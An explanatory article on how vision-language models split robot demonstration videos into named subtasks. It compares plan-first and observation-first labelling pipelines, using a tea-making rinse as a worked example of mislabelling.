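# Vision-language models that split demonstration videos into named subtasks

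## What it means to split a demonstration into named subtasks

Subtask labelling means dividing a recording of a task into shorter segments and describing each one in writing. Robot-learning groups train robots on the labelled recordings so that the robots can learn the individual steps of a task as well as the task as a whole. Until recently, people wrote most of the descriptions. Groups now increasingly use large AI models that take in video and produce text, and these models label collections of tens of thousands of hours.

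A demonstration is a recording of a task being done, made so that a robot can learn from it. The demonstrator either does the task directly or steers a robot through it. The recording contains camera images and usually some record of movement, such as the joint angles of the arm. Somebody else, or a model, normally labels the recording afterwards, with little to work from beyond the recording itself and a short instruction such as "clean the kitchen".

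The labelling models are vision-language models (VLMs), which are pretrained on images or video together with text. The survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns an image into numerical features, a projector converts the features into a form that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model produces the answer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, meaning a learned rule for turning what the robot senses into what it does next. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Builders usually start from a VLM. RT-2, an early example in the survey, represents robot movements as text tokens so that a pretrained VLM can learn them the way it learned words. One VLM can therefore name the steps in the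 recordings while another learns to act from those names.

A subtask is a stretch of a demonstration with a start, an end and a short description. Salfity, Wanna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Semantic Evaluation Metrics for Foundation Models in Post-Hoc Analysis*, write it as a triple,

$$s = (k_{\text{start}}, k_{\text{end}}, \zeta),$$

where the two $k$'s are time steps and $\zeta$ is the description. A decomposition is the ordered list of such triples for one demonstration, and a boundary is the moment at which one subtask ends and the next begins. In their worked example a robot arm stacks one cube on another in 62 time steps and eight subtasks. The list opens with (0, 10, "Move to above Cube A") and closes with (59, 62, "Return home").

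That example has a correct answer because the robot arm was driven by a finite state machine, a program that steps through a fixed list of stages, so the list existed before the arm moved. Even then, Salfity and colleagues allow that one recording can have several correct decompositions, since a designer chooses the wording and how finely to divide the task. When a person gives the demonstration, there is no program to check the subtasks against. The person may have had a full list of steps in mind, part of one, or none, and the camera recorded only the movements.

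Research groups split demonstrations into subtasks of very different sizes. The skills in *Hi Robot* (2025) mostly last between one and three seconds. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits "put the cup into the drawer" into picking up the cup, opening the drawer and placing the cup inside, and the segments in its collection average about nine seconds. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats grasping, carrying and releasing an object as a single subtask, so picking up the cup and placing it would normally share one name.

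The description can also include the purpose of the visible movement. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) asks its captioning model for the intended action, and the caption for a failed attempt still states the goal. Under that rule, "insert the plug" is the right label for a stretch of video in which the plug never goes in.

### Why robot builders want the labels

The most direct use of named subtasks is to train a policy that follows short instructions. "Open the fridge door" specifies what a robot should do in the next two seconds much more precisely than "clean the kitchen" does. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained the policy in *π0.7* (2026) on examples that can include both the overall task and the current subtask. A person can then talk the robot through a task it wasn't trained on, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the company can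 use the record of that coaching to train a planner that gives similar instructions on its own.

Planners are the second use. A planner takes the overall task and the current camera images and outputs the next subtask. In *π0.5* (2025) one network does this job and the moving as well. Given "clean the bedroom", it might produce "pick up pillow" and then act on those words. Its designers write the arrangement as

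$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \, \pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell),$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ the overall instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ the predicted subtask and $a$ the movements. The right-hand factor is the planner and the left-hand one the policy. The overall instruction $\ell$ is missing from the policy's factor. Once the planner has produced "pick up the plate", the movements depend on those words and on the robot's observations, and "put away the dishes" no longer enters. A wrong name in the training data can therefore do harm twice, by teaching the planner a wrong next step and by teaching the policy to attach the wrong movements to a phrase.

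The gains from subtask labels vary. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PDRVLA*, turned subtask labels into about 1.1 million question-and-answer examples about, for instance, which subtask is under way, which comes next, or which remain. They then tested a policy that predicts its own subtask before acting. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 attempts at each, it succeeded 32.25% of the time, against 26.25% for a separately trained policy without subtasks. On another benchmark, where success was already near 90%, the gain was 0.3 percentage points. Wrong labels can also do harm. When the same policy refreshed its subtask only once every 32 batches of movements on the kitchen tasks, leaving it with out-of-date instructions, success fell to 20.63%, below that of the policy without subtasks.

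Labels also let engineers reuse pieces of long recordings. A two-minute kitchen video may contain eight seconds of folding a cloth, which someone training a robot to fold won't find without a label. To make such pieces reusable, Wei and colleagues labeled recordings from 16 sources with one vocabulary of 29 skills. Leng and colleagues use timestamped captions to filter and rebalance a training collection. Rebalancing is useful when a few subtasks dominate, as in the corpus of Wu and colleagues, where moving an object and moving an empty hand make up most of the subtasks, while cutting, folding and stirring are rare.

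### From hand labels to model labels

Two older methods, hand annotation and rules based on movement signals, are still in use. For *RoboSubtaskNet* (2026), people labelled every video frame by frame from a fixed vocabulary, and the *π0.5* team labelled by hand all its robot recordings that involved several subtasks. Rules are cheaper. The GHOST method, as *H2RBench* (2026) describes it, picks out key frames where the robot's gripper opens or closes. For video of human hands, it uses the distance between thumb and index finger, with a threshold set by hand for each task. Such rules find when to cut but don't name the subtasks. *SPARC* (2026) uses gripper phases to cut the recording, then a language model, Qwen3.6-30B, to match the pieces to the instruction and word them. A VLM can both cut and name the subtasks from the images alone, even where no gripper signal exists, and at low cost. In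 2024, Salfity and colleagues calculated that an annotator earning $14.41 an hour would have to label a whole recording in under 30 seconds to match the cost of GPT-4V. In 2026, Wei and colleagues put careful human annotation at about $100 per hour of video, against $3.51 for GPT-5.6-sol and $0.051 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that they ran themselves.

The models at those prices differ in accuracy. Human reviewers in the same study checked 100 recordings and counted one as correct only if every subtask had the right meaning and sensible boundaries. GPT-5.6-sol passed on 46% and Qwen3.8-27B on 25%. Some VLMs also cost nearly as much as human labeling. Leng and colleagues report $88.49 per video hour for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, which is close to the human price, and $0.72 for Flora, the set of smaller models they trained for the purpose. On small projects, people can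 still check the results. For the real-robot tasks in *ActMem* (2026), a VLM generated the labels and people spot-checked them.

Current training collections are too large for people to check every label. The corpus behind PDRVLA, from October 2026, has subtask labels on about 1.88 million episodes, or 1.79 billion frames and 20,101 hours. Wang and colleagues kept any labels that came with their source datasets and had Qwen3.8-27B write the rest. The model processed 78 million frames, 4.4% of the total, typically sampled at one per second, and software then copied each segment's label to every frame in it. About five in six of the question-and-answer examples they built from the combined labels rely on labels the model wrote. The 25% pass rate is for the same model, but it does not carry over directly because the two groups used different prompts and data.

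Wu and colleagues assembled the second, larger corpus for LingBot-VLA 2.0, a VLA released in July 2026. It contains around 60,000 hours of video, with 50,000 hours of recordings from 20 types of robot and 10,000 hours of people filmed from their own point of view. Human annotators removed blurred or misaligned robot videos. A fully automated pipeline built on Qwen3.6-27B then labelled each stretch of video with one of 18 action categories, the main object and a short free-text instruction. Labelling this corpus would cost about $6 million at the human rate of $100 per video hour, and about $3,000 at five cents an hour. Speed is no obstacle either, since Leng and colleagues report labelling up to 200,000 hours of video a day on 512 GPUs.

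### An example: making tea

In an invented example, a demonstrator is told to "make tea". The demonstrator pours hot water on the leaves in a small pot, pours that first infusion over the cups and discards it, then refills the pot and brews the tea to drink. The second step could be called "pour tea into cups", "discard the water", or "rinse the leaves and warm the cups". The last name describes what the demonstrator meant to do.

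Discarding the first infusion is a well-documented step in gongfu tea, a Chinese way of brewing with a small pot, many leaves and short infusions. The Confucius Institute at Goldsmiths in London tells brewers to cover the leaves in boiling water and discard it quickly, which removes dust and opens the leaves. The tea magazine TeaMuse describes almost exactly the sequence in the example, in which the rinse goes into the cups and then into a draining tray before the real brewing starts. (Both also warm the vessels with plain water beforehand, while the demonstrator here warms them with the first infusion instead.) Ye, Wang and colleagues (2019) drafted a written standard for the procedure as practiced in Chaozhou, in southern China, *Technical regulation of Chaozhou gongfu tea ceremony*, for the China Tea Science Society. China put the Chaozhou ritual on its national intangible heritage list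 in 2008, according to China Daily's *Gongfu tea* (2021).

Even in China, most people make tea without throwing away the first infusion. The Confucius Institute notes that in everyday settings people often just add leaves to a cup or pot of hot water. A labeller who expects steeping, pouring and drinking would naturally label a stretch of video in which tea runs from a pot into cups as "pour tea into cups".

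The name describes the movement accurately, but it is wrong as a step in this person's tea-making because it turns a rinse into a serving. A planner trained on it would learn that serving comes before the proper brew, and a policy could learn that "pour tea into cups" ends with the tea in the drain. "Discard the water" avoids that mistake but leaves out the purpose of the step, so it doesn't explain why the liquid was poured over the cups first. A robot would need the third name to determine that the step is finished when the leaves are wet and the cups are warm. To choose that name, a labeller must either know the custom or work it out from what follows.

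The older methods would not have settled where this step begins and ends or what to call it. If the demonstrator keeps hold of the pot, a rule that watches for the hand to open or close gives no boundary between tipping out the rinse and whatever comes before or after it. The 18 fixed categories of Wu and colleagues include "pour", which covers tilting a container to dispense its contents, but none for rinsing, warming or discarding, so the purpose of the step would have to go into the free-text instruction. The VLM's wording there may depend on whether its pipeline has it list the expected steps before it processes the video or describe the video first. At one frame per second, a five-second rinse provides only about five images.

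All three names fit those images, so the images alone don't show whether the chosen label describes the demonstrator's plan or the plan of people who make tea the way the labeller expects. It is also unclear how anyone would find out if the label were wrong.

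## Writing the plan before watching the video

A VLM can list the usual steps of making tea without seeing anyone make it, and plan-first labelling relies on that ability. The model first writes down the likely subtasks based on the instruction, and sometimes one image of the scene, then searches the recording for them.

In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, called TREAD, to fix a shortage of language in robot datasets. A long demonstration contains many actions but usually comes with a single instruction, so a policy is trained on few distinct phrases and tends to rely more on the images than on the words. Splitting each recording into named subtasks produces more phrases paired with movements without new recordings.

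TREAD calls Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google VLM, three times. The planning call supplies the instruction and the first frame of the recording. The prompt casts the model as a robot arm with a simple gripper. The model points to up to eight objects, works out where they are and what might get in the way, and lists the "possible sub-task motions" that the task will need. With $G$ for the VLM, $o_1$ for the first frame and $\ell$ for the instruction, the plan is

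$$[\tilde{\ell}^1, \ldots, \tilde{\ell}^z] = G(o_1, \ell),$$

where the model also chooses the number of subtasks, $z$. The first frame can change the answer. "Place bowl in the top drawer" should produce three subtasks if the drawer is closed and two if it is already open.

The timing call supplies the whole video, $v$, together with that list, and the model returns a start and an end time for each subtask:

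$$[(\tilde{\tau}^1, \tilde{\ell}^1), \ldots, (\tilde{\tau}^z, \tilde{\ell}^z)] = G(v, [\tilde{\ell}^1, \ldots, \tilde{\ell}^z]).$$

Here $\tilde{\tau}^i$ is the piece of the recording that goes with the $i$-th label. The prompt includes three worked examples and an instruction to merge approaching an object with grasping it, and placing an object with releasing it.

In a last call, the model receives each label with the first frame of its piece and writes paraphrases that mention colour, shape or position. TREAD keeps one per label. "Pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". If the timing call has attached the wrong label to a piece, the paraphrase will repeat the mistake, because the model rewords the label without checking it against the video.

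Kuramshin and colleagues plan first because they got poor results when they asked the model to segment the video in one shot. They report that supplying the subtasks made the segmentation "qualitatively better", but they give no error counts for either method, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### What TREAD's labels did for robot policies

The team tested TREAD on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which people had steered a robot arm through household tasks. They labelled five demonstrations per task and report splitting 82 tasks into 146 subtasks. That is fewer than two per task, yet their published example has eight: grasp, lift, move and place for a white mug, then the same four for a chocolate pudding. So 146 is probably the number of distinct descriptions, not segments. The number of recordings is also unclear, because five for each of 82 tasks would be 410, but the paper gives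 570.

They then trained two existing robot policies, π0-FAST and Octo, on three mixtures of data: the original recordings alone, the originals plus the subtask pieces, and the originals plus the pieces with paraphrased labels. The tests covered 14 familiar tasks with reworded instructions, seven familiar instructions in scenes where the policy had not met them, and a set of long tasks from the training data. Each policy had 30 attempts per task. These are the success rates in percent:

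| Test | π0-FAST, originals | with subtasks | with paraphrases | Octo, originals | with subtasks | with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, single goal | 47 | 77 | 67 | 82 | 76 | 91 |
| Reworded, both of two goals | 36 | 35 | 39 | 30 | 28 | 31 |
| New scene, single goal | 28 | 31 | 34 | 7 | 27 | 22 |
| New scene, at least one of two goals | 73 | 82 | 82 | 13 | 50 | 43 |
| New scene, both of two goals | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
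| Long familiar tasks, both goals | 57 | 43 | 57 | 40 | 41 | 38 |

Averaged over all the tests, the full method raised π0-FAST from 49% to 53% and Octo from 41% to 47%. The gains are mostly on short tasks or on one half of a longer task. In new scenes, no policy trained on subtasks completed both goals, whereas π0-FAST trained without them did so 7% of the time. The standard errors in Kuramshin and colleagues' table are large, at 20 points on the 47% figure and 14 on the 67% beside it. The paper's text assigns the gains of 20 and 9 points on reworded single-goal tasks to the wrong policies, which the table above corrects. The labels were evidently good enough to train on, but success at standard LIBERO tasks doesn't show whether the labels would fit an unusual demonstration.

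### Placing the cuts with motion data

*InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) also plans first, but gives the model more information for placing the boundaries. It limits each subtask, called a primitive, to one main motion, such as "lift upward" or "close gripper", so that a robot can reuse primitives to build new skills. Gemini 3 Flash turns the task description into an ordered list of primitives, guided by a few examples that show how finely to divide the task.

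The model then goes through a thinned-out version of the video and assigns each frame to one of the primitives on the list. Every frame comes with a caption computed from the robot's own record of its movements. The example in the paper reads as follows, split here into its parts:

| Part of the caption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Frame 120` | the frame's number in the recording |
| `EE x=+0.213 y=-0.041 z=+0.118` | position of the end effector, the working end of the arm |
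| `rx=+3.04 ry=-0.02 rz=+1.57` | its orientation |
| `dx=+0.004 dy=-0.001 dz=-0.012` | how far it has just moved along each axis |
| `dom=-z` | the dominant motion |

The caption also gives the overall size of the horizontal movement, the vertical movement and the rotation. The units appear to be metres and radians, and in the team's prompts for their physical arm $z$ points up. So at frame 120 the gripper is moving down by about 12 millimetres per reading and sideways by about 4, and hardly turning. That fits "lower gripper" and counts against "lift upward", whereas a single image of a gripper just above a block could fit either.

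In a final pass, the model revisits each boundary and reconciles the point where the arm's motion changes with the first frame that clearly shows the new primitive. If the task uses a gripper, its opening and closing also mark boundaries. This produces labelled segments with no gaps between them, and each segment becomes a separate training example. In one experiment, 150 demonstrations of picking up and placing a block yielded more than 700 segments of seven types.

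In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4.1 only the instruction, with no image, and ask what the robot must do to succeed "regardless of variations in execution". Each subtask must begin with moving, rotating, opening or closing the gripper. Software separately cuts the recording wherever the gripper starts or stops opening or closing. If the number of pieces equals the number of planned subtasks, the software pairs them in order. If the numbers differ, GPT-4.1 sets the boundaries from a text list of the arm's movements, without receiving the video.

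### Two demonstrators, one plan

Suppose two people each receive the instruction "make tea" and start with the same pot, leaves and cups in view. One discards the first infusion and the other serves it. TREAD's planning call receives the same input for both, so for a video $v$ with first frame $o_1$,

$$P(\text{plan} \mid v, \ell) = P(\text{plan} \mid o_1, \ell).$$

Nothing that happens after the first frame affects the plan. The two lists may still differ a little because a VLM samples its answers with some randomness, but the difference wouldn't depend on who rinsed the leaves. InSight and CycleVLA don't use even the first frame to write the plan, so everyone who receives the same instruction gets the same plan, apart from that randomness.

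The first frame can hint at the steps that follow. If it shows a small clay pot on a draining tray with a row of tiny cups, the model might include a rinse in its plan. It would then include one for every demonstrator with that equipment, even those who skip the rinse, because the layout of the table is only general evidence of what a person will do.

Whatever distinguishes one demonstrator from another therefore has to enter when the model matches the plan to the recording. For CycleVLA it is possible to say exactly how much room that leaves. When GPT-4.1 sets the boundaries, Ma and colleagues require it to assign every time step to exactly one subtask, in sequence and without gaps. For a recording of $T$ steps and a plan of $K$ subtasks, a labelling is then just a choice of $K-1$ starting points for the later subtasks,

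$$1 < b_1 < b_2 < \cdots < b_{K-1} \leq T.$$

The model can move the points where one step ends and the next begins, but it cannot record an extra step, a repeated step or two steps in the opposite order. For example, the plan "fill the pot, pour tea into the cups, hand over the cups" has two movable points. The demonstrator who rinses fills the pot twice and pours twice, but the plan has no separate segment for the rinse. If the pouring segment starts at the second pour, the whole rinse is labelled "fill the pot". If it starts at the first, the rinse and the refilling of the pot are both labelled "pour tea into the cups".

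The wording of the CycleVLA prompt makes small departures from the plan even harder to notice. It tells the model that the recording comes from an "optimal policy" that completed the task, although people controlled the robot in the LIBERO demonstrations. It also tells the model that brief movements which conflict with those before and after them are probably noise. This is sensible for motion labels computed from noisy measurements, but a demonstrator who nudges a bowl aside, or misses a grasp and tries again, also produces such movements.

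### How much the video can correct

InSight's procedure seems to have similar limits. The model assigns each frame to a primitive from the plan, and Wang, Osterberg and colleagues describe no option for a frame that matches none of them. The set of primitives grows only when the model proposes a new one while planning. Their appendix prints the prompts for planning new tasks but not the one for segmenting demonstrations, so the segmentation prompt may contain an exception that they don't describe.

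The motion captions help with some mismatches. If the arm is moving down during a segment labelled "lift upward", the caption shows the conflict, and the model can move the boundary. Moving the boundary corrects the timing, but it can't add a step that the plan lacks. The captions also can't distinguish two actions that use the same motion for different purposes. Tilting a pot to rinse the cups and tilting it to fill them would both appear as a rotation.

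TREAD's prompt is more permissive. It lists the subtasks as "possible" and instructs the model to return the ones it observes, with time ranges. This wording could allow a model to leave out a step that never happened, or to leave part of the video unlabelled. The prompt has no instruction about adding or reordering steps, but the paper's algorithm returns exactly the $z$ labels it was given.

The worked examples in the prompt also encourage the model to copy the list. In the one that Kuramshin and colleagues print, the task is to put a white mug on the left plate, but the list has the robot carry the mug to the right plate and place it there. The sample answer first restates the task with the left plate, then gives times for all four listed steps in order, including the two that name the right plate, with no mention of the contradiction.

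The text doesn't show which plate the mug ended up on. The list could be wrong, or both descriptions could be right from opposite sides of the table, since the robot's left may be the camera's right. Either way, Gemini receives this exchange as an example of a good answer before it labels a new video. The prompt thus demonstrates repeating a plan that conflicts with the instruction, when it could have demonstrated how to correct one. This single example doesn't establish how often Gemini copied a wrong step into the dataset.

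Dropping the separate planning call doesn't by itself remove these limits. *AtomVLA* (2026) puts the sampled frames and the overall goal in a single prompt. The prompt still requires the model to use a standard vocabulary and cover every frame, so the model has to give an unexpected stretch of video one of the standard names.

A prompt in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives the model more freedom by supplying the recorded motions before it proposes any subtasks. In one sample answer, for opening a cabinet door, the arm pulls the door, swings left, repositions itself and then pushes the door fully open. A planner given only the instruction "open the cabinet door" would probably not list the repositioning and the push. The model must still assign every timestamp to a subtask, so it cannot leave an unexplained movement unnamed.

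### The case for planning first

The biggest advantage of plan-first labelling is probably consistent naming. InSight's planner compares each primitive it needs for a new task with the list of primitives that the policy already knows. If one is missing, the robot tries to learn it through trial runs. If half the training segments said "lift upward" and the other half "raise the block", the policy would have fewer examples of each phrase, and a planner that used a third wording could make the robot try to learn something it can already do. With consistent names, Wang, Osterberg and colleagues were able to have a real arm chain 14 primitives to unscrew a bottle cap and pour out the contents, and it succeeded in 80% of 25 trials. The robot learned some of those primitives through its own practice rather than from the labelled demonstrations.

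Planning first doesn't guarantee consistent names. TREAD writes a new plan for each recording and has no fixed vocabulary, and in the published example it labels the chocolate pudding "the small rectangular object". CycleVLA is stricter, permitting only four openings, and it also runs GPT-4.1 at a low temperature, which makes the answers less random.

A plan also sets how finely to divide the task. Without a plan, a model may label a movement "pick up the mug" in one recording and split the same movement into three subtasks in the next. InSight's rule of one main motion per primitive and TREAD's rule about merging the approach with the grasp both keep subtasks comparable across recordings.

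Some evidence suggests that the boundaries are accurate, too. Ma and colleagues had five people inspect 40 LIBERO demonstrations and correct the start and end times where necessary. The average correction was 5.7 time steps, or 3.8% in relative terms. Because the reviewers adjusted only the times, the result doesn't show whether the list of subtasks was right.

For many robot datasets, the list will usually be right. A gripper can't lift a mug before grasping it. The drawer-opening demonstrations in InSight have three primitives (move to the handle, close the gripper, pull), and a competent operator would have trouble doing them in any other order. The list is more likely to be wrong for longer tasks such as making tea, where people can choose the order, repeat a step or add one that the labeller has never encountered.

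For such tasks, a group can also collect some of the missing information during recording. In their own real-robot experiments, which include hanging a teapot and packing cookware, Ma and colleagues had the operator press a key at each subtask boundary. The key presses recorded where the demonstrator placed each boundary, but not what the demonstrator would have called each step.

TREAD's stated reason for planning first may already be out of date, since it rests on how a 2025 model handled video. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* describes a tool that uses a Qwen model to label robot recordings directly. For a 30-second "make a cup of tea" recording, it returns four subtasks, from walking to the counter to turning on the burner. According to the company, the same prompt a year earlier would have produced labels that mentioned a teapot that was never in frame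 and split one grab in two. It credits the improvement to better base models, not a clever method. This is a developer's example, not a controlled comparison. If the improvement holds more widely, better boundaries become a weak reason to write the plan first, and a fixed vocabulary could provide most of the consistency without a fixed order of steps.

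## Describing the video first and grouping the descriptions

In observation-first labelling, the model describes or cuts the video without a prior list of steps, and the subtasks come from its output. An unplanned step, such as a rinse, can therefore get its own segment. Whether it does depends on how many frames of it the model receives, which names the prompt permits, and how the pipeline merges neighbouring descriptions.

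### Cutting where the captions change

A simple way to do this is to caption single frames and cut the recording wherever the caption changes. Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025), in *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*, tried it on 22 recordings of a simulated robot arm that people steered with a 3D mouse. In ten of them the arm opens a door, and in the other twelve it moves a cereal box into one of four compartments. The procedure has four steps:

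1. Keep one time step in 20, with its camera image and the robot's own measurements: seven joint angles, the opening of the gripper, and the position and orientation of the end effector.
2. Have GPT-4V write a caption for each image, with the measurements in the prompt.
3. Turn each caption into a list of 768 numbers with a sentence encoder, a language model trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.
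4. Compare each list with the next, and place a boundary wherever the similarity falls below a threshold.

With $e_j$ for the numbers that represent caption $j$, and $\theta$ for the threshold, a boundary falls between captions $j$ and $j+1$ if

$$\cos(e_j, e_{j+1}) = \frac{e_j \cdot e_{j+1}}{\lVert e_j \rVert \, \lVert e_{j+1} \rVert} < \theta.$$

The door recordings average 580 time steps and the box recordings 539, which gives about 29 and 27 captions per recording. The published examples use $\theta = 0.65$. A higher threshold produces more boundaries, so the researchers control how fine the subtasks are by choosing $\theta$.

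Suzuki and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the robot's measurements, and also had GPT-4V summarise the captions into one instruction for the whole recording. The summaries averaged 25.2 words without the measurements and 35.45 with them. On the door task, GPT-4V recognised the object and the action equally well either way, and the extra words mostly gave directions such as "downward". On the box task, the measurements helped it identify which compartment the box went into. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a VLM without motion data can produce "generalized or superficial" captions, which is a concern for anyone who wants to know what a particular demonstrator did.

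The measurements also produced more boundaries, and the difference tended to grow as the threshold rose. One would expect this, since a caption that mentions direction will change whenever the arm turns. The researchers consider the extra boundaries more accurate and say the results match human intuition, but they don't score the boundaries against a reference decomposition.

They do report some wrong boundaries caused by the wording. The encoder compares only sentences, so a change of sentence structure can look like a change of activity. The opposite mistake also seems likely for tea, because "pours tea over the cups" and "pours tea into the cups" describe different activities but differ by only one word.

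The prompt that Suzuki and colleagues print doesn't name the task, so their method is one of the purest cases of observation-first labelling, though the prompt does include a worked example about stacking cubes and asks for instructions to give to a robot. One resulting caption describes the arm as having gripped the door handle and being "ready to turn it". A gripper on a handle looks the same whether it is about to turn the handle or let go, so the model must have inferred the turn from neighbouring images or from how door handles are usually used.

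### What one frame per second leaves of a short action

For PDRVLA, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B divide the video into subtasks and name them in one step. The pipeline samples one frame per second and groups the frames into windows of at most 128, with consecutive windows sharing 16 frames. The model returns descriptions and boundaries for each window. Where two windows overlap, software keeps each frame's answer from the window whose midpoint is closer to that frame.

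For example, in a four-minute recording with sampled frames numbered 0 to 239, one window covers frames 0 to 127 and the other covers 112 to 239, with midpoints at 63.5 and 175.5. Frames 112 to 119 are closer to the first midpoint and get their labels from the earlier window, while frames 120 to 127 get theirs from the later one. This avoids relying on a window's outermost frames, where the model has context on only one side.

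Each window still covers only about two minutes of video. Suppose the tea-maker pours off the first infusion as a rinse at 1:50, refills the pot at 2:10 and serves at 3:30. The rinse, at frame 110, falls only in the earlier window, which ends at frame 127. The model therefore labels it without any image of the refill or the serving, which are the best evidence that the first pour was a rinse.

The corpus averages about 25 recorded frames per second, so one sampled image typically determines the label of about 25 frames. Frames after the last predicted boundary receive the label "done".

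An action that lasts two seconds appears in two of the images given to the model, one second apart, regardless of when it begins. The model doesn't receive the other 48 or so recorded frames. If the action is tipping the rinse out of the pot, both images may show a tilted pot above the cups without showing where the liquid ends up. More generally, an action of $n + r$ seconds, with $n$ a whole number and $r$ a fraction of a second, appears in $n$ images with probability $1 - r$ and in $n + 1$ with probability $r$. An action of 0.8 seconds therefore has a 20% chance of appearing in no image. Skills that last only a second or two are common in robot data, including Hi Robot's.

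Even when the model labels both images correctly, the segment boundaries are inaccurate. If the software extends each label forward until the next sampled frame, each segment starts and ends up to a second late. The average delay is half a second, so on average a quarter of a two-second action gets the previous action's label. If each frame instead takes the label of the nearest sample, the average mislabelled share falls to one-eighth. Wang and colleagues don't specify which method they used. They sample short recordings more densely, but that doesn't help with a short action inside a long recording.

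A pipeline can sample frames closer together around the moment an action starts. Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Action Localization with Iterative Visual Prompting*, put evenly spaced frames into one grid image and had GPT-4o choose the frame nearest to the start of an action. Their software then halved the time window around that frame, sampled it again and repeated the question. With 25 frames per grid and a one-minute video, the frames are about 2.4 seconds apart in the first round and 0.3 seconds apart in the fourth. The method labelled over 60% of frames correctly in tests on cooking videos.

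However, the search needs a description of what to look for, and the prompt in those tests contains the full sequence of tasks in the video. The search also depends on its first round, which can miss a brief action. Wake and colleagues dealt with this in a ten-minute cooking video by searching five seconds at a time. A pipeline that describes the video first could similarly start with a coarse description and then sample more densely around each change it finds.

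### Making tea with eighteen labels

Free descriptions vary from one recording to the next, so many groups restrict the wording. Wu and colleagues allow 18 action labels for LingBot-VLA 2.0. Fifteen are things a hand or gripper does to an object: move, pour, push, pull, rotate, open, close, attach, detach, fold, unfold, wipe, stir, cut and press. The other three are "transit" for moving an empty gripper, "idle" for arms at rest, and "other" for anything not on the list. The model places a boundary only when the object changes, the type of action changes, or a sustained pause marks the move to a new sub-goal.

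Applied by hand to the tea-maker who rinses, and leaving out the transits, these rules give roughly the following:

| What the demonstrator does | Action label | Main object |
|---|---|---|
| Pours hot water on the leaves | pour | kettle |
| Pours the first infusion over the cups | pour | pot |
| Tips the cups out into a tray | pour | cup |
| Refills the pot | pour | kettle |
| Waits for the tea to brew | idle | – |
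| Serves the tea | pour | pot |

Someone who skipped the rinse would get "pour, kettle", "idle" and "pour, pot". The labels therefore show that one demonstrator did an extra round of pouring and where it came in the sequence, which a fixed three-step plan would not. But the rinse and the serving have the same action and the same object, so only the free-text instruction distinguishes them. The label "other" doesn't help, because pouring is on the list and the rinse doesn't look out of place.

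The result also depends on what counts as the main object. If the model names the liquid instead of the vessel, the second and third rows both become "pour, tea", so they merge into one subtask unless a pause separates them. They also merge if the demonstrator pours over the cups and on into the tray without putting down the pot.

Wu and colleagues filter idle stretches out of the training data, which is sensible when a robot is standing still for no reason. In tea-making, the same filter would remove the brewing. That wait is a step, and its length is one of the main differences between gongfu tea and a large pot left to steep.

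A vocabulary is thus already a set of expectations about what people do with objects, and so is a merging rule. LingBot's pipeline groups grasping, carrying and releasing together, but the annotation prompt for *PerturBot* (2026) separates them. It requires four segments for moving an object across a table (grasp, lift, move to, put down) and lets the model merge two skills only if they occur within one second and it can't separate them. *AtomVLA* requires each task to have between two and five subtasks. The tea-maker in the table has six, so a labeller following that rule would have to merge or drop at least one, and a rinse seems a likely candidate.

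These differences make it hard to infer anything about a demonstrator from the number of subtasks. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) divides a LIBERO demonstration with a white mug and a chocolate pudding into four segments. TREAD's published example, with the same two objects, has eight. LingBot's rule would probably give two segments, plus transits.

*Differentiate-and-Inject* also cuts the video and names the pieces in separate steps. Software cuts the recording where the gripper grasps or releases something, and a VLM then uses eight frames to choose each piece's name from a list of candidate subtasks. *AtomicVLA* (2026) uses more motion data, cutting by the main direction in which the arm moves or turns as well as by the gripper's state. Cutting this way keeps the task's usual order of steps from affecting the boundaries, although the names can still come from a fixed list.

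To make the names more reliable, *Differentiate-and-Inject* has the VLM classify each piece several times and takes the majority answer. This removes random mistakes but makes consistent ones more common. If the model calls a rinse "serve tea" in 60% of independent answers and names it correctly in the rest, a majority vote over five answers is wrong 68% of the time, and one over 25 answers about 85%.

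### Matching the pieces to what the robot can do

*RDD* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, uses a second robot dataset to decide where to cut the videos. If a robot's planner learns from subtasks unlike those in its policy's training data, the planner may later assign subtasks the policy can't perform. RDD therefore looks for the decomposition whose segments most resemble those the policy was trained on.

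The method reduces each piece to its first and last images, which an image encoder turns into numbers. It finds the most similar segment in the policy's training data and scores the match. With $I$ for the piece, $\tilde{I}$ for its closest match, $|I|$ for the length of a piece, $V(I)$ for the numbers from its two images and $\delta$ for the distance between two such sets of numbers, the similarity is

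$$\text{sim}(I, \tilde{I}) = -\left[\delta\big(V(I), V(\tilde{I})\big) + \alpha \left|1 - \frac{|I|}{|\tilde{I}|}\right|\right].$$

The left-hand term penalises images that look different and the right-hand term penalises a difference in length, with $\alpha$ setting the balance between them. The best decomposition $P^*$ is the one with the highest total,

$$P^* = \arg\max_{P} \sum_{I \in P} |I| \, \text{sim}(I, \tilde{I}).$$

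Multiplying by length matters because every score is zero or negative. Without it, each extra piece would add another penalty, and the method would favour long pieces. Multiplying keeps the total the same when a piece is split into parts that match the training data equally well.

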